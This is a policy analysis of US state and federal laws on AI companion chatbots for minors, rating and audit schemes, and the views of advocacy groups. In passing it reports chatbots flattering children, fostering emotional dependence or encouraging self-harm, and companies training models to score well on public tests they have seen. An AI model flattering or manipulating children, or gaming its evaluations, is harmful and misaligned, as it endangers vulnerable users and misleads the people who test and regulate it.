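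Connecticut's rules are similar. The enacted text lets a company offer a companion to a known minor if it has measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent encouragement of self-harm, romantic interaction, manipulation and other harms. Some accounts describe the rules as much stricter. Tobey and colleagues write that the state forbids companies to offer minors a companion if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" listed harms. An official analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) shows that an earlier version of the bill contained such a ban. Legislators removed it before the bill became law.

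A determined user can get almost any language model to produce something harmful, so a ban based on what a bot can do could exclude minors from nearly all bots. Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a California bill with a similar test, in October 2025 because he feared that result.

New York's list of twelve features is broader than the other two. It includes suggesting the chatbot is human or has feelings, implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, offering personal opinions, flattering the user, and asking unprompted questions about their emotions. The chatbot also can't use personal or health information that a minor gave it more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The law covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language, which describes practically every chatbot.

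Tech:NYC, which represents technology companies in the city, said the law could restrict tutoring, homework help, coding assistants and career platforms, according to The Express Tribune's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026). The law's wording gives the group some reason to worry. For example, a chatbot might tell a 13-year-old, "As your tutor, I think your second paragraph is brilliant." That remark implies a professional relationship, offers an opinion and may count as flattery. If the chatbot also remembers from last week that she is dyslexic, it breaks the rule on memory. The law exempts bots for research and technical assistance, but only if they can't discuss anything else.

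Still, a company could offer New York's minors a plainer chatbot that corrects the paragraph and explains why. The loss Tech:NYC describes would mostly come from companies deciding that a separate version isn't worth the trouble. The Business Council predicted something like this when it argued that the earlier version of the bill would effectively ban minors from useful tools. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that the law's broad wording raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

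The two states also treat mistakes differently. California requires reasonable measures, so an occasional bad reply isn't necessarily a violation. New York bars the feature itself, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Suppose that New York minors receive a million replies a day from one chatbot and that one in 10,000 breaks a rule:

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × $25,000 = $2.5 million a day

A court might not count each reply separately, and the attorney general would rarely seek the maximum. Even so, no current chatbot is reliable enough to avoid every such reply.

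### Who tests the chatbot

It takes far more work to find out whether a chatbot encourages emotional dependence than to find out whether a cashier asks for identification, which a teenager can test by trying to buy a game. From July 2027, SB 1119 requires companies to assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment must cite the public benchmarks (standard tests) that the company consulted. If the company used only public tests, it must justify not using others. This rule is useful because a company can train a model to do well on a test it has seen.

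Outside audits follow by January 2029 and then every two years. They have three limits:

- The auditor reports on whether the company has set up and followed the required policies. That includes its records of testing, but the auditor doesn't have to run new tests on the chatbot.
- The public gets only a high-level summary. The attorney general gets a longer one and can request the full report for cause, but it stays confidential.
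- Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

The exemption partly addresses the American Innovators Network's objection, reported in the California Assembly's *SB 1119*, that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups. It also leaves out most companies that specialize in companions, since even Character.AI, one of the largest, was earning far less than the threshold. So the audits will cover OpenAI, Google and Meta years before they cover a typical girlfriend app, although the design rules apply to all of them.

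New York does not require testing before release. Its attorney general must set up a website for complaints and will have to find violations through those complaints or the office's own tests. Complaints may not reveal flattery, because a 12-year-old who likes her companion is unlikely to report it.

### What a chatbot rating could measure

No state has created a chatbot equivalent of the ESRB. An early version of California's AB 1064 would have set up a state board to sort AI products by their risk to children, but legislators dropped the board before passing the bill. A chatbot has no finished content for raters to review, so they would have to rate something else.

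One option is to rate chatbots by their features, such as whether they remember earlier sessions, play romantic roles, send messages first, let users create characters or claim to have feelings. A reviewer could check most of these in an afternoon, and the answers would stay accurate until the company changed the product. The rating would also cover companionship, which Apple's questionnaire leaves out. But two chatbots with the same features can behave very differently when a child mentions self-harm.

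A rating could instead depend on results from standard tests. Software would hold scripted conversations in the role of children of various ages, and reviewers would count the harmful replies. The number of conversations matters here. If a chatbot fails with probability *p* in each independent conversation, the chance of *n* conversations without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives a simple rule:

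highest plausible failure rate after *n* clean conversations ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 300 test conversations without a failure, the chatbot's true failure rate could still be about 1%. If children held a million conversations with it each month, up to 10,000 could fail. To lower that upper limit to one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure. Software can run and grade that many cheaply, but people would have to check at least a sample of the grades.

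The calculation also assumes that the scripts resemble what children write. Short scripts are especially likely to miss problems that develop over weeks. In Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT, only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered parental alerts, so a rater who used only new accounts would have seen none.

Updates also complicate testing, because a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight. A test result would have to apply only to the version tested. SB 1119 already requires a new risk assessment before a company releases any update that "materially changes" how the chatbot works, and a rating body could require a new test for the same updates. Companies would initially decide which updates qualify. Feature ratings would stay valid through more updates than test results, so it might make sense to set the minimum age by features and use regular tests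 to decide whether the chatbot keeps that age rating.

### Who could refuse an unrated chatbot

Game publishers applied for ESRB ratings because major retailers and console makers wouldn't carry unrated games. A chatbot rating would need a similar penalty for going unrated, and it's hard to find anyone who could impose one on the largest assistants. Apple and Google could require ratings for apps, but OpenAI and Google run their models on their own websites, where only parents could block a child's access.

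Smaller companion companies depend more on other companies. Many presumably rent a model from a larger developer, all need a web host, and those that charge users need a payment company. Any of these suppliers could refuse to serve an unrated companion. A site that runs a free model on its own computers and charges nothing would be almost as hard to reach as before.

Legislators have mostly chosen not to put pressure on these suppliers. Georgia's law doesn't hold app stores, hosting companies or search engines liable just for providing access to a companion. Connecticut's doesn't apply to a developer that supplies a model to another company unless the developer alone determines how people use it. There are reasonable grounds for this, since a host can't read every conversation on its servers. But if a rating system existed, a host could easily check whether a companion had a rating.

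Schools might be the most practical place to start. A district that bought only rated assistants would give large companies a reason to apply for ratings, though it would not affect which assistants pupils used at home.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a chatbot law, but both chambers have made some progress on children's online safety. On 29 June 2026, the House approved the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117 (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). Its main chatbot provision would require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI. The bill would set a national minimum and allow states to adopt stronger protections, though 44 attorneys general feared that it would limit their power to enforce those protections.

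A Senate committee approved four competing bills on 5 August. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that they cover addictive design and AI chatbots, and that several senators had called the House package "toothless". The committee approved one of the four, the Kids Online Safety Act, unanimously, according to Hagen (2026) in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. The Act's central requirement is a duty of care, meaning platforms must design their products with children's safety in mind. The House left this duty out. The two chambers still have to agree on the duty and on whether federal law should override state AI laws.

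The GUARD Act is the strictest of the federal proposals. Protzmann reports that it would require age verification for all chatbot users and prohibit minors from using AI companions. The bill defines companions as chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. It is the only state or federal measure described here that would deny minors a companion no matter how safe the company made it. It would face the same constitutional obstacles as California's ban on selling violent games to minors.

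### Strict limits, parental choice or self-regulation

Common Sense Media wants companies to remove companion features from products that minors use. Its founder, Jim Steyer, called New York's second law "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country". The group helped to develop that law, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*, so it isn't a neutral judge of it. The group's case is that simulated companionship is dangerous for children and that companies won't remove it unless a law makes them. Research on the first claim is still thin, but there is better evidence for the second. Several companies added safeguards only after lawsuits or regulators' inquiries, and tests found that some of the safeguards worked poorly.

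The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which published Ambrose's report, opposes much of what California and New York have done. Ambrose argues that legislators are copying social media rules that never worked well, and advises against age checks for all users, bans for minors, time limits and restrictions on content. Ambrose also warns against making sycophancy a scapegoat. Ambrose prefers an optional child flag on the device, better parental controls, digital literacy and more research, but also supports some regulation, including rules on conversations about suicide and clear standards for AI that offers licensed professional services.

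ITIF and Common Sense Media agree that chatbots need rules for a child in crisis. They disagree mainly about companionship itself and about whether adults or children should bear the burden when a user's age is uncertain. California's approach makes adults prove their age or accept a limited product, while ITIF's flag wouldn't protect children whose parents never switched it on. ITIF's plan is better for privacy and for adults, but it would probably miss many of the children legislators are most worried about.

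Protzmann argues for self-regulation on behalf of BBB National Programs, a nonprofit that runs industry self-regulation schemes. As state laws diverge, companies may prefer a single set of safety and transparency standards to a different chatbot for each state. BBB National Programs has an interest in the idea, since Protzmann presents it as well placed to help, citing its decades of work on children's privacy and advertising. COPPA is a precedent because it treats companies as compliant if they follow the rules of an FTC-approved industry program. The main weakness is enforcement, since retailers backed the ESRB and a chatbot program would have no equivalent on the web.

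Australia gives industry standards legal force. Industry associations drafted its online safety codes, and eSafety registered them in September 2025, which allows it to enforce them with fines. Those that cover AI companions took effect in March 2026. The codes require services that can generate certain kinds of content, such as sexually explicit material and material that encourages self-harm, to keep it from children. According to Olunrewaju, Australia and the United Kingdom both focus on categories of content. These categories are easier to define than companionship, but a bot that never mentions sex or self-harm could comply and still make a lonely child dependent on it.

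Connecticut has given industry standards legal force too, but no regulator has to approve them first. A company that admits minors must "meet or exceed industry standards", but the act doesn't name any. If the industry agrees on weak standards, Connecticut's protections will be weak as well. If it hasn't agreed on any by 1 January 2027, a judge may have to decide what they are.
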